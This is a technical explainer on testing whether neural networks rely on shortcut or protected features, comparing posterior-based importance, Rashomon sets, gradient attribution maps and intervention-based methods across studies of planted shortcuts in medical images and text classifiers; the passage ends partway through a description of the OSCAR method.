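# Posterior-based variable importance as a test of whether a neural network relies on a shortcut or protected feature

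## What it means for a network to rely on an input

Variable importance is a family of statistical methods that score how much each input of a predictive model matters. Analysts use the scores to study the process behind a dataset and to check whether a trained model relies on inputs it should not use. Many scores for neural networks are computed from a single trained network, often from its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Others are computed from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over models or over the effects of inputs, given the training data. Both kinds of score are less reliable when a suspect input is strongly correlated with legitimate ones, because a network can then make nearly the same predictions by relying on different inputs.

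Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one). The network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new images from those sites but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, which was not in the training data. A separate network identified the hospital from the image more than 99.9 per cent of the time. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that both sites had the same rate of pneumonia, performance held up on the Indiana images. When they made the rates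 differ about tenfold, the AUC rose on new images from the training sites but not on those from Indiana. They could not rule out every other difference between the hospitals, but the results fit a network that relies on which hospital an image came from as well as on the lungs.

The hospital is a *shortcut*, an input that predicts the label in the training data but has no legitimate connection to the task. Shortcuts can be perfect predictors. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding them in medical imaging, gives the example of a dataset in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fractures without error.

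A *protected feature* is an attribute, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not depend. The objection to using it is legal or moral, so it may still predict well both in training and in use. According to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026), Commissioner Ricardo Lara wants to stop car insurers from using a driver's marital status. An insurer stores marital status as a column of data and can delete that column.

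Deleting a protected feature does less good if a *proxy* remains, meaning a permitted input from which a model can partly infer that feature. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chest X-rays, from which networks can accurately estimate age and sex. Enlarged hearts are more common in older adults, so an estimate of age helps a network that is supposed to be looking at the heart. Proxies matter in law too. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, holds that civil rights law covers practices that look neutral but needlessly and unfairly harm a group.

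### Many networks, one accuracy

Reduce the X-ray case to two numbers. Let c measure something legitimate, such as the opacity of the lungs, and let s be a marker of the hospital, scaled so that s and c nearly always agree. (The agreement is closer than in the real pneumonia data.) The network is about as simple as a network can be:

f = a·s + b·c

Suppose that the labels come from c plus noise, y = c + e, and that s = c + d, where d is a small discrepancy with mean zero, unrelated to c and to the noise. Substituting for s gives

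f = (a + b)·c + a·d

When a + b = 1, this equals c + a·d, and the mean squared error is σ² + a²δ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and δ² is the variance of d. If s and c were identical, δ² would be zero and every pair (a, b) on the line a + b = 1 would fit equally well. These pairs include (0, 1), which ignores the shortcut, (1, 0), which uses only the shortcut, and (3, −2).

When s and c differ only slightly, the two networks still have nearly equal errors. If c and the noise have variance 1 and d has variance 0.01, the correlation between s and c is about 0.995. The network that uses only c then has an error of 1.00, and the network that uses only s has an error of 1.01. If both are run on the same test cases, it takes roughly 1,600 cases for the gap to reach two standard errors. An auditor with only one of the networks has a harder task, because an error of 1.01 could as easily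 come from slightly noisier labels.

The two networks give different outputs when s and c disagree. When s = 1 and c = 0, the output is a. A network *relies* on an input if its output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners. It had learned location, and no test on the original layout could have revealed that.

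*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut more strictly. A spurious feature must carry information about the label during training that the core feature lacks, and none during deployment. In this example, s does not meet this definition because c already contains all the information s has about y, but a network with a = 1 still relies on s.

### Three questions under one word

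The word "importance" covers three different questions:

- What does this network compute?
- What do networks that fit the data tend to use?
- What generates the labels?

In *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish importance for a fitted model, for a learning algorithm and for the data-generating process.

In the example with s and c, all three answers can differ. The labels depend on c, and s plays no part in generating them. Suppose most engineers train with a penalty on a² + b², as is common. That penalty is smallest on the line a + b = 1 when a = b = 0.5, so their networks end up near an even split. One engineer omits the penalty and starts training from a = 0.8, b = 0. When s and c are practically equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so training settles at a = 0.9, b = 0.1.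 Reliance on s is then 0.9 in this network and about 0.5 in networks generally.

Starting points have this sort of effect in large systems too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found that choices such as the initialisation could alter a model's behaviour in use without changing its ordinary test performance. A network can also rely on an input that is unrelated to the label. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) consider the model f = x₁ − x₂, where the two inputs are identical and have nothing to do with the label. The model's output on real data is always zero, but shuffling x₁ among the cases raises the squared error from 1 to 3.

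Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on who needs it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model does, with a biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a leukaemia drug, for whom the particular model matters little. The researchers compared two versions of a score that divides a prediction among the inputs. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs was much better at finding changes that lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default. The version that keeps the correlations recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that the researchers had made causal.

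Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, prove that an importance score for a fitted model and one for the population agree in large samples if the fitted predictors approach the best possible ones fast enough. But both scores compare accuracy with and without an input, and the theorem measures the predictors' closeness on data from the population. All the networks with a + b = 1 make nearly the same predictions on such data, so the theorem does not determine a.

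The direct way to test whether this network relies on s is to change s alone and watch the output. That is easy when the inputs are two columns of numbers, but hard when they are images. Cooke and colleagues built a tool that adds one finding to a real chest X-ray and tries to leave the rest unchanged. In every network they tested, adding one condition shifted the predictions for others. Even Ark+, the least affected network, ranked the tested findings 20 to 58 percentiles higher after the tool added a lung mass. But for each added condition other than an enlarged heart, at least 35 per cent of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, so some of these shifts may be correct readings of an imperfect edit.

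### From a range of networks to a posterior

Finding out what networks that fit the data tend to use requires studying the whole population of them. One way is to measure how much their reliance on an input could vary. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on an input as its expected loss after shuffling that input across cases, divided by its ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. The paper then takes every model in a class whose loss is within a set margin of a reference model's (a "Rashomon set") and reports the lowest and highest ratios among them. For s and c, with a margin of 0.01 above the loss of the network that uses only c, the ratio for s ranges from about 1 to about 3, since shuffling s raises the error of the network that uses only s from 1.01 to 3.01. Such sets are hard to compute for all but simple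 classes of model, as *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also stresses, and the 2018 paper left the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

A range also doesn't show which networks are typical. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues predicted the label equally well, then tested networks on cases where the cues disagreed. On drawn shapes, all three architectures relied on colour far more than on shape, size or orientation. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These preferences were weaker, but their order was the same across ten random starts. Scimeca and colleagues also found that weight settings that use the favoured cue fill far more of the space of possible weights. Training can also favour a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut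 Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a two-layer network under gradient training, a simple shortcut competes with a more complicated true signal and eventually suppresses it.

A posterior replaces the bare range with a weighting. Write w for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. The *prior*, p(w), states how plausible each setting of the weights is before anyone looks at the data. The *likelihood*, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data if w were the true setting, so it rewards a good fit. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*:

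p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities add up to one. A *Bayesian neural network* has such a distribution over some or all of its weights in place of single values. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Goan and Fookes, 2020) explains that computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for most networks, so analysts have to approximate it.

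For s and c the likelihood is high all along the line a + b = 1 and nearly flat there, so the prior has a large say in which values of a come out as plausible. More data can change that. The logarithm of the posterior is a sum of a prior term that stays fixed and a likelihood term that grows with every case. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe trained networks by a sum of the same shape: L, the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus N·D, where N is the number of training cases and D the extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. A complicated legitimate rule then beats a simple shortcut once

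N > (L_legitimate − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_legitimate)

If the legitimate rule takes 500 more bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per label, the switch happens at 50,000 cases. If s and c predict equally well, the saving per label is zero and no amount of data will cause the switch. On images of coloured digits, the features that networks used followed the order this account predicts.

A posterior primarily describes what networks that fit the data tend to use, and the network under audit is one point in that distribution. The posterior can support a conclusion about that network if the posterior for a is narrow and there is good reason to think that the prior and likelihood fairly describe the process that produced the network. Another option is to change which predictor is deployed. Goan and Fookes write a Bayesian prediction as the average output over the posterior. If that average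 is the deployed predictor, its reliance on s is exactly the posterior mean of a, even if hardly any single network has that value. An analyst can also partly address the problem by freezing most of a trained network's weights and putting a posterior over the rest.

Without such a link, the step needs an assumption. Fisher and colleagues stated theirs when they studied COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model, so they fitted their own models to its scores and assumed that at least one good fit relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did. Under that assumption, the range of reliance across their well-fitting models contains COMPAS's true reliance, and they concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores.

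### Marginal and conditional importance

An importance score can also measure two different things about the data. *Marginal importance* is the association between an input alone and the output. *Conditional importance* is what the input adds to the prediction once the other inputs are known. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, which has the same structure as s and c, the label equals X₁, and X₂ is X₁ plus a little noise. X₂ alone predicts the label well, but it adds nothing once X₁ is known. An input can also have conditional importance without marginal importance. If the label indicates whether two fair coins landed differently, neither coin alone helps predict it, but the two together predict it perfectly.

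Collinearity, meaning strong linear correlation among the inputs, makes the two measures differ even when an input helps to generate the label. Suppose the example is changed so that s and c, each with variance 1 and correlation ρ, contribute equally, giving y = 0.5·s + 0.5·c + e. Alone, s explains (0.5 + 0.5ρ)² of the variance of y. Added to c, it explains a further 0.25·(1 − ρ²), because c already accounts for all but 1 − ρ² of the variance of s. At ρ = 0 both figures are 0.25, but at ρ = 0.995 they are 0.995 and 0.0025. The same holds for c, so when the correlation is high, each input looks almost dispensable even though the two together carry the whole signal.

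Neither conditional importance nor marginal association measures how much a network relies on an input. When the labels come from c alone, s has no conditional importance, yet a network with a = 1 uses only s. Marginal association can suggest reliance where there is none. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index, but the version of their score that keeps correlations still gave body mass index some credit. They thought this could be useful because it may expose a model that has picked up an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates.

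Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that any importance score should be zero exactly when an input adds nothing given the other inputs. They accept that giving overlapping inputs lower scores does not suit every purpose. For example, floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of a house's price, but both are useful for predicting it. They also assume that no input is an exact function of the others. If s and c were always equal, each would score zero because the other supplies the same information, yet dropping both would lose that information.

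## Gradient maps on networks with planted shortcuts

An auditor who has a trained network's weights can compute its gradients quickly, and many explanations of image classifiers are based on them. Researchers test whether such explanations reveal a shortcut by planting one. They add a marker to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and check whether the explanation highlights the marker.

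### Turning gradients into a map

An *attribution* is a score for how much an input contributed to one prediction. For an image, every pixel gets a score, and the scores form a map that an analyst can lay over the picture.

The simplest score is the *input gradient*. Write F(x) for the network's score for some class, given the image x. The map then shows, for each pixel i,

|∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

A large value in a gradient map means that the class score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. For the network f = a·s + b·c, the gradient with respect to the shortcut s is a, which is the network's reliance on s. The correlation between s and c does not affect this calculation, which uses only the trained network and not the training data.

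Image classifiers are not linear, though, and a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes around one input. Suppose a network's output equals s from s = 0 to s = 1 and stays at 1 for larger s. At s = 2 the gradient is zero, yet changing s to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

*Integrated gradients* gets round this by adding up gradients along a path. The analyst picks a baseline image x′, often all black, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image:

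IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dt

In the example just given, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest. The integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), but they depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline scores zero even if the network relies on it, so a black marker scores zero against a black baseline.

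*SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, which evens out erratic jumps between neighbouring pixels. Software computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards through the network's layers, and *guided backpropagation* alters this step. Many units in image networks output zero unless their input is positive. Guided backpropagation lets the signal through such a unit only if the unit was active and the signal is positive, so the result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes.

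Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution, which divides one prediction among the inputs, from how the prediction would change if someone altered an input. They also note that the two versions of the score that Chen and colleagues compared, one breaking the correlations between inputs and one keeping them, agree only when the inputs are independent. Inputs like s and c are as dependent as two inputs can be. Attribution methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

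### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that started this line of work in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. They asked whether an explanation could alert her to the problem.

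They used three sets of images: hand radiographs in five stages of bone age, knee radiographs in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They added each signal to the training images of only one class. In the hand radiographs, for example, they put the tag on the pre-puberty class.

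A shortcut in the training data does not guarantee that the network relies on it, so Adebayo and colleagues tested each network with a *spurious score*. Take images without the signal that the network does not put in the signal's class, j. Add the signal to each. The score is the share that now moves into class j:

score = P(prediction with the signal = j | prediction without it ≠ j)

They labelled a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

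The score comes from a direct intervention on the signal, so it gives researchers a known answer to compare each map with. It is a coarse measure of reliance, however, because it counts only changes of class. Suppose the network f = a·s + b·c puts a case in the class when f exceeds 0.5, and that s and c are both 0 in the cases tested. Setting s to 1 raises the output from 0 to a. A network with a = 0.9 has a spurious score of 1, while a network with a = 0.4 has a score of 0, although its output also depends on s. The cut-offs therefore pick out clear cases of reliance, and a "normal" network may still respond weakly to the tag.

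To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. With this index they calculated the following:

- The *known-signal* measure compares a spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
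- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on an image without the signal. A high value means that nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
- The *false-alarm* measure compares the maps of a normal and a spurious network on an image with the signal. A high value means that the map looks much the same whether or not the network relies on the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

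The results for the hand radiographs were as follows.

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

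The known-signal scores are encouraging if the engineer already suspects the tag, and guided backpropagation has the best ones. She can take an X-ray with a tag, compute the map for the pre-puberty class and see the tag highlighted.

### Missed shortcuts and false alarms

Gradient maps can fail in two ways. They may not show a shortcut that the user never suspected, and they may highlight a marker that has little effect on the network. These failures have different causes, and a method can fix one without fixing the other.

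The engineer will miss the tag if the images she inspects don't contain it, because a map can only highlight what is in the picture. The cause-for-concern scores of 0.35 to 0.39 are low by Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, so the spurious and normal networks produced different maps on ordinary images. But the engineer has only one network, and she cannot tell that its map is unusual without a normal counterpart to compare it with.

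The maps located the blurred background poorly, even in images that contained it. Their similarity to the ideal map was at most 0.21 for the hands, 0.31 for the knees and 0.35 for the dogs. It is less certain how badly they failed for the hands, because an appendix lists figures of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blurred hand images under a label the paper does not define. For the tag, the figures under the same label are close to the known-signal scores.

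False alarms are the bigger problem for an auditor who sees a highlighted tag, because the highlight is weak evidence of reliance if a normal network would produce much the same map. Normal networks almost never changed their classification when the tag appeared, yet their maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal tag map. The input gradient did worse on the dog photographs, where its maps from normal networks scored 0.76 and its maps from networks that relied on the tag scored only 0.71.

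The formulas may explain some of this. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's summed gradient by its distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a bright tag scores higher than a darker patch with equal gradients. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that guided backpropagation maps do not change with the weights in a network's higher layers. Such maps can't show what those layers do with the tag.

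Other explanation methods also had trouble with unsuspected shortcuts. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms, but did not reveal the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. They also tried software that cuts images into segments and proposes its own concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images.

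Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

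Without a warning, participants gave the spurious network a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the explanations. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Some of this doubt was general, since people who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3. With a warning, the median for the spurious network fell to 2 among those who saw TCAV scores but stayed at 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad.

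### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret. They built an artificial explainer whose maps were pure noise. It scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for a perfect explainer, and the two scored almost the same on the cause-for-concern measure.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. A separate classifier then learned to tell whether an explanation came from a network that relied on the artefact. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from 60 networks it had not seen. Guessing would score 0.5, and the noise explainer scored 0.512.

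Integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes and at least 0.987 on the other. On the second set, accuracy was at least 0.984 even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues judged that a person would find no obvious, usable sign of the shortcut in those maps. They concluded that explanations often contain a lot of information about shortcuts in a form people can't perceive.

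This counters the claim that the maps are uninformative, but it does little to help the engineer with the knee X-rays. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of them with the same artefact it later had to detect, whereas she has one network and no list of candidate shortcuts. The classifier may also have detected some other effect of training on altered images, since the two groups of networks differed in their training data as well as in their reliance on the shortcut.

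### Looking for the shortcut in the training images

A tag that is missing from the test image may still be present in the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use this to tackle the problem of the missed shortcut. Their method attributes a prediction to regions of training images instead of regions of the test image. It begins by measuring how similarly a training image and a test image pull on the network's weights:

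S = cos(∇_w L(test), ∇_w L(train))

Here L is the loss on an image and w is the weights. If S is strongly positive, another training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. If S is negative, the step would increase that loss. The map is the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image.

In one test, Bacha and George added a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based mapping method, highlighted mainly the sheep in the test image. The new method identified sheep with the square as the most influential training images, and its maps highlighted the square.

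Bacha and George repeated the idea with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using dogs, ships and cars. They added a coloured patch to a share of the dog images, varied that share in 17 steps from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained a new network at each step. As the share rose, the networks increasingly mistook patched ships for dogs. For five patched ships at each step, the researchers found the ten most harmful training images and measured how much of the strongest tenth of the map fell inside the patch. That fraction rose along with the patch's effect on the predictions, though they show this only in a graph and with few test images.

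They also checked the maps by intervening on the training images, in a test without a planted shortcut. They kept only the top 20 per cent of an influential image's pixels, trained for one more step and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent instead. So the maps find pixels that matter for training, but an analyst still has to look at the highlighted patch and recognise it as a shortcut.

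### Changing the input instead

Three studies from 2026 change the input and record how the prediction changes. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that read an image and a text together, built on the language model Gemma 3. Its method, counterfactual modality attribution, searches for small edits to the image and the text that change the predicted class. It then restores the original image, the original text or both, and divides the change in score among the image, the text and their interaction. Suppose the score is 4 for the original pair, −2 when both are edited, 3 when only the image is restored and −1.5 when only the text is restored. The image then accounts for 3 − (−2) = 5 points of the total change of 6, the text for 0.5 and the interaction for the remaining 0.5.

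Hasić and colleagues added a small corner marker to 2 per cent of a set of handwritten digits and a line of text naming a site to another 2 per cent. They also added a hospital marker to 6 per cent of a set of radiology studies. They then flagged predictions whose split between image and text was unusual for that classifier. This method separated predictions that followed a shortcut from shortcut-free ones with an AUC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the radiology studies. The regions the method edited overlapped closely with the planted image markers (0.97 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match).

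On the same task, a gradient map, which multiplies each input's gradient by its value, had an AUC of 0.713 on the digits and 0.460 on the radiology studies, which is slightly worse than guessing. Its overlap with the image markers was zero. It also produced a false alarm, assigning 77 per cent of the attribution to the image for a classifier that had learned to report a number that appeared only in the text.

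These are the most recent figures for a gradient map on planted shortcuts, but each group had only 10 to 15 candidate inputs. The flagging also depends on the shortcut being rare. If a classifier relied on the hospital marker in every X-ray, heavy reliance on the image would be usual, and no input would stand out.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on images by masking a concept that the user names, such as "smiling". A model that links images and text finds 50 pictures that show the concept, then locates and masks the relevant patches. The score is the average drop in the predicted probability, scaled down if the drop varies a lot between pictures.

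The test added a coloured block to the training images, with a different colour for each class, at 11 rates from 0 to 100 per cent. As the block became more common, a network needed the pictures' real content less, so the scores for real concepts were expected to fall, and they did. Their correlation with the networks' declining performance on images without the block was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. The paper describes the performance measure in two different ways.

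Tokas and colleagues did not score the block. An auditor would see only that every concept on the list mattered less than expected, and would have to guess what the network was using instead. The method also requires each concept to occupy a particular region of the image, so it cannot score a change in lighting.

### When correlated cues change together

Text makes some interventions easier, because software can check whether a word is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used this to look for shortcuts that occur naturally in training data. Their system first screens for candidates and then intervenes:

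1. A language model proposes surface cues, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each as a short test that a computer can run.
2. Statistical tests keep the cues that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The system looks at cases where the cue is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the classifier still predicts the cue's label unusually often.
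4. A language model edits the text to remove the cue and keep the meaning. The system then measures the change in the predicted probability of the cue's label, p(edited) − p(original).

Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as exploited if the probability falls by more than 0.03 on average and the fall is statistically significant. They tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten cues associated with the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One cue combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data, but removing it had no reliable effect on either classifier.

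Even this kind of test can overstate a cue's contribution when cues are correlated. When several cues occur in the same text, the system by default removes them together, so the change in probability is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, joint removal implicated all ten candidate cues, six of which contained words for demographic groups. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time and kept the others, one of the ten was no longer implicated for BERT.

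Edits that preserve meaning can also hide reliance. In film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment cues they could test had a significant effect. They take this as the right answer because the task is about sentiment words. But if an edit removes "wonderful" and the review must stay positive, other wording has to express the praise. The classifier may have relied on "wonderful" and then on its replacement. In terms of s and c, the edit removes one input while the other still supplies the same information, or more of it.

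None of these experiments includes a posterior-based measure, but the same design would work for one. An analyst would train networks on tagged images, compute a posterior-based score for the tag, and compare it with the spurious score. The analyst would first have to treat the tag as one input, since it covers many pixels that always change together.

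## Protected features that gradients miss

A hospital tag occupies one visible patch of an X-ray, but protected features such as sex or race often take other forms. Sex may be a single column of zeros and ones in an insurer's records, or it may leave faint traces across almost all of a medical image. Gradients can miss a network's reliance on a protected feature in either form, though for different reasons.

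### A jump between two values

Let a be a yes/no protected feature, coded 0 or 1. Suppose that, with the other inputs fixed, a network computes the probability of refusing a loan as

f(a) = sigmoid(20(a − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At a = 0 the output is about 0.00005, and at a = 1 it is about 0.99995, so this feature alone decides the case. The derivative is

f′(a) = 20 · f(a) · (1 − f(a))

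and it equals about 0.0009 at both values. It reaches 5 halfway between them, at a = 0.5, but no applicant has that value. Averaging the gradient over a million applicants doesn't help, because every one of them is at 0 or 1.

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but the feature a can only be 0 or 1. The training data contain only these two values, so they don't determine the curve in between. The function g(a) = a gives nearly the same outputs as f for every real applicant, but its gradient is 1. The function h(a) = 6a² − 4a³ − a also goes from 0 to 1, yet its gradient at both end points is −1, which has the wrong sign.

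Features with more than two values can cause the same problem. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank stress tests and loan losses, points out that risk models often sort continuous quantities into bands. The derivative is then zero within each band and undefined at the edges. If an insurer charges all drivers under 25 more, the gradient of its price with respect to age is zero for almost every driver.

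The simplest remedy is a *finite difference*, f(1) − f(0), which is 0.9999 here and takes two runs of the network. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect of a categorical feature as the change in prediction when one category replaces another and the other inputs stay fixed. It also warns that models can behave unreliably where training cases are scarce. For example, changing the recorded sex of a pregnant patient creates a record unlike any in the training data.

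Integrated gradients also detects the jump, and with a baseline of a = 0 it gives the same 0.9999. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method to give a feature a non-zero score whenever an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Plain gradients violate this condition. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In this example, five evenly spaced calculations from 0.2 to 1 would give 0.86, and ten would give 1.00.

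The condition covers only cases where a single feature differs from the baseline. Suppose a network computes min(3a, b) for an applicant with a = 1 and b = 1. On the straight path from a baseline of zeros, b is always smaller than 3a, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to b and none to a. Yet changing a to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. An auditor can avoid this by choosing a baseline that differs from the applicant only in a, but the score is then just the difference between the two outputs.

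Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, tested plain and integrated gradients on 14 networks whose weights they had set by hand so that each detected a particular group of atoms in a molecule. The inputs were strings of zeros and ones. When the output flattened off at 1, the plain gradient ranked the relevant atoms no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.500, while integrated gradients scored 0.999. With an output stage that did not flatten off, the plain gradient scored 0.972.

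Integrated gradients sometimes assigned importance to an atom that had no effect on the prediction, because the atom altered the gradients at artificial inputs between the baseline and the actual molecule. For one group of atoms, its ranking was imperfect in about 15 per cent of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues caution that hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in trained networks.

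### A feature that many inputs carry

A medical image has no column for sex or race, so an auditor can't directly switch the value. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on datasets they weren't trained on. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible for a person. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55. In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions highlighted by saliency maps, the AUC fell but stayed at or above 0.67, so the maps had missed some of the information about race.

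A gradient map can miss a feature that is spread across the whole image, because each pixel has only a small effect on the output. Suppose a protected feature raises every pixel by 1 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total). If the network's output includes the average of the pixels, the feature raises the output by 1, but the gradient for each pixel is only about 0.00002. Now suppose a sign of disease raises 500 pixels by 1 and the output by 0.5. Each of those pixels has a gradient of about 0.001, so the sign appears about 50 times as bright on the map, although its total effect is half as large.

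A network that diagnoses disease does not necessarily rely on race just because race can be predicted from the image. A network can also *encode* a feature, meaning that its internal values carry information about it, without using that information in its output. Researchers often test for encoding by freezing the network and training a new output on its last internal layer. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* did this for age with three chest X-ray networks. The average error was 11.3 to 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained entirely to predict age. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports similar traces of age, race and sex across several kinds of medical image. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest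 X-ray disease detection models*, write that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information it encodes.

### OSCAR: comparing where networks look

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, try to detect use by comparing attribution maps from different networks. Their method, OSCAR, needs two networks besides the one under audit. The baseline network does the same task but learns from data in which the protected feature is roughly balanced across the labels. The other network predicts the protected feature itself. The comparison has four steps:

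1. Compute an attribution map for each network on each test image, by default with Grad-CAM.
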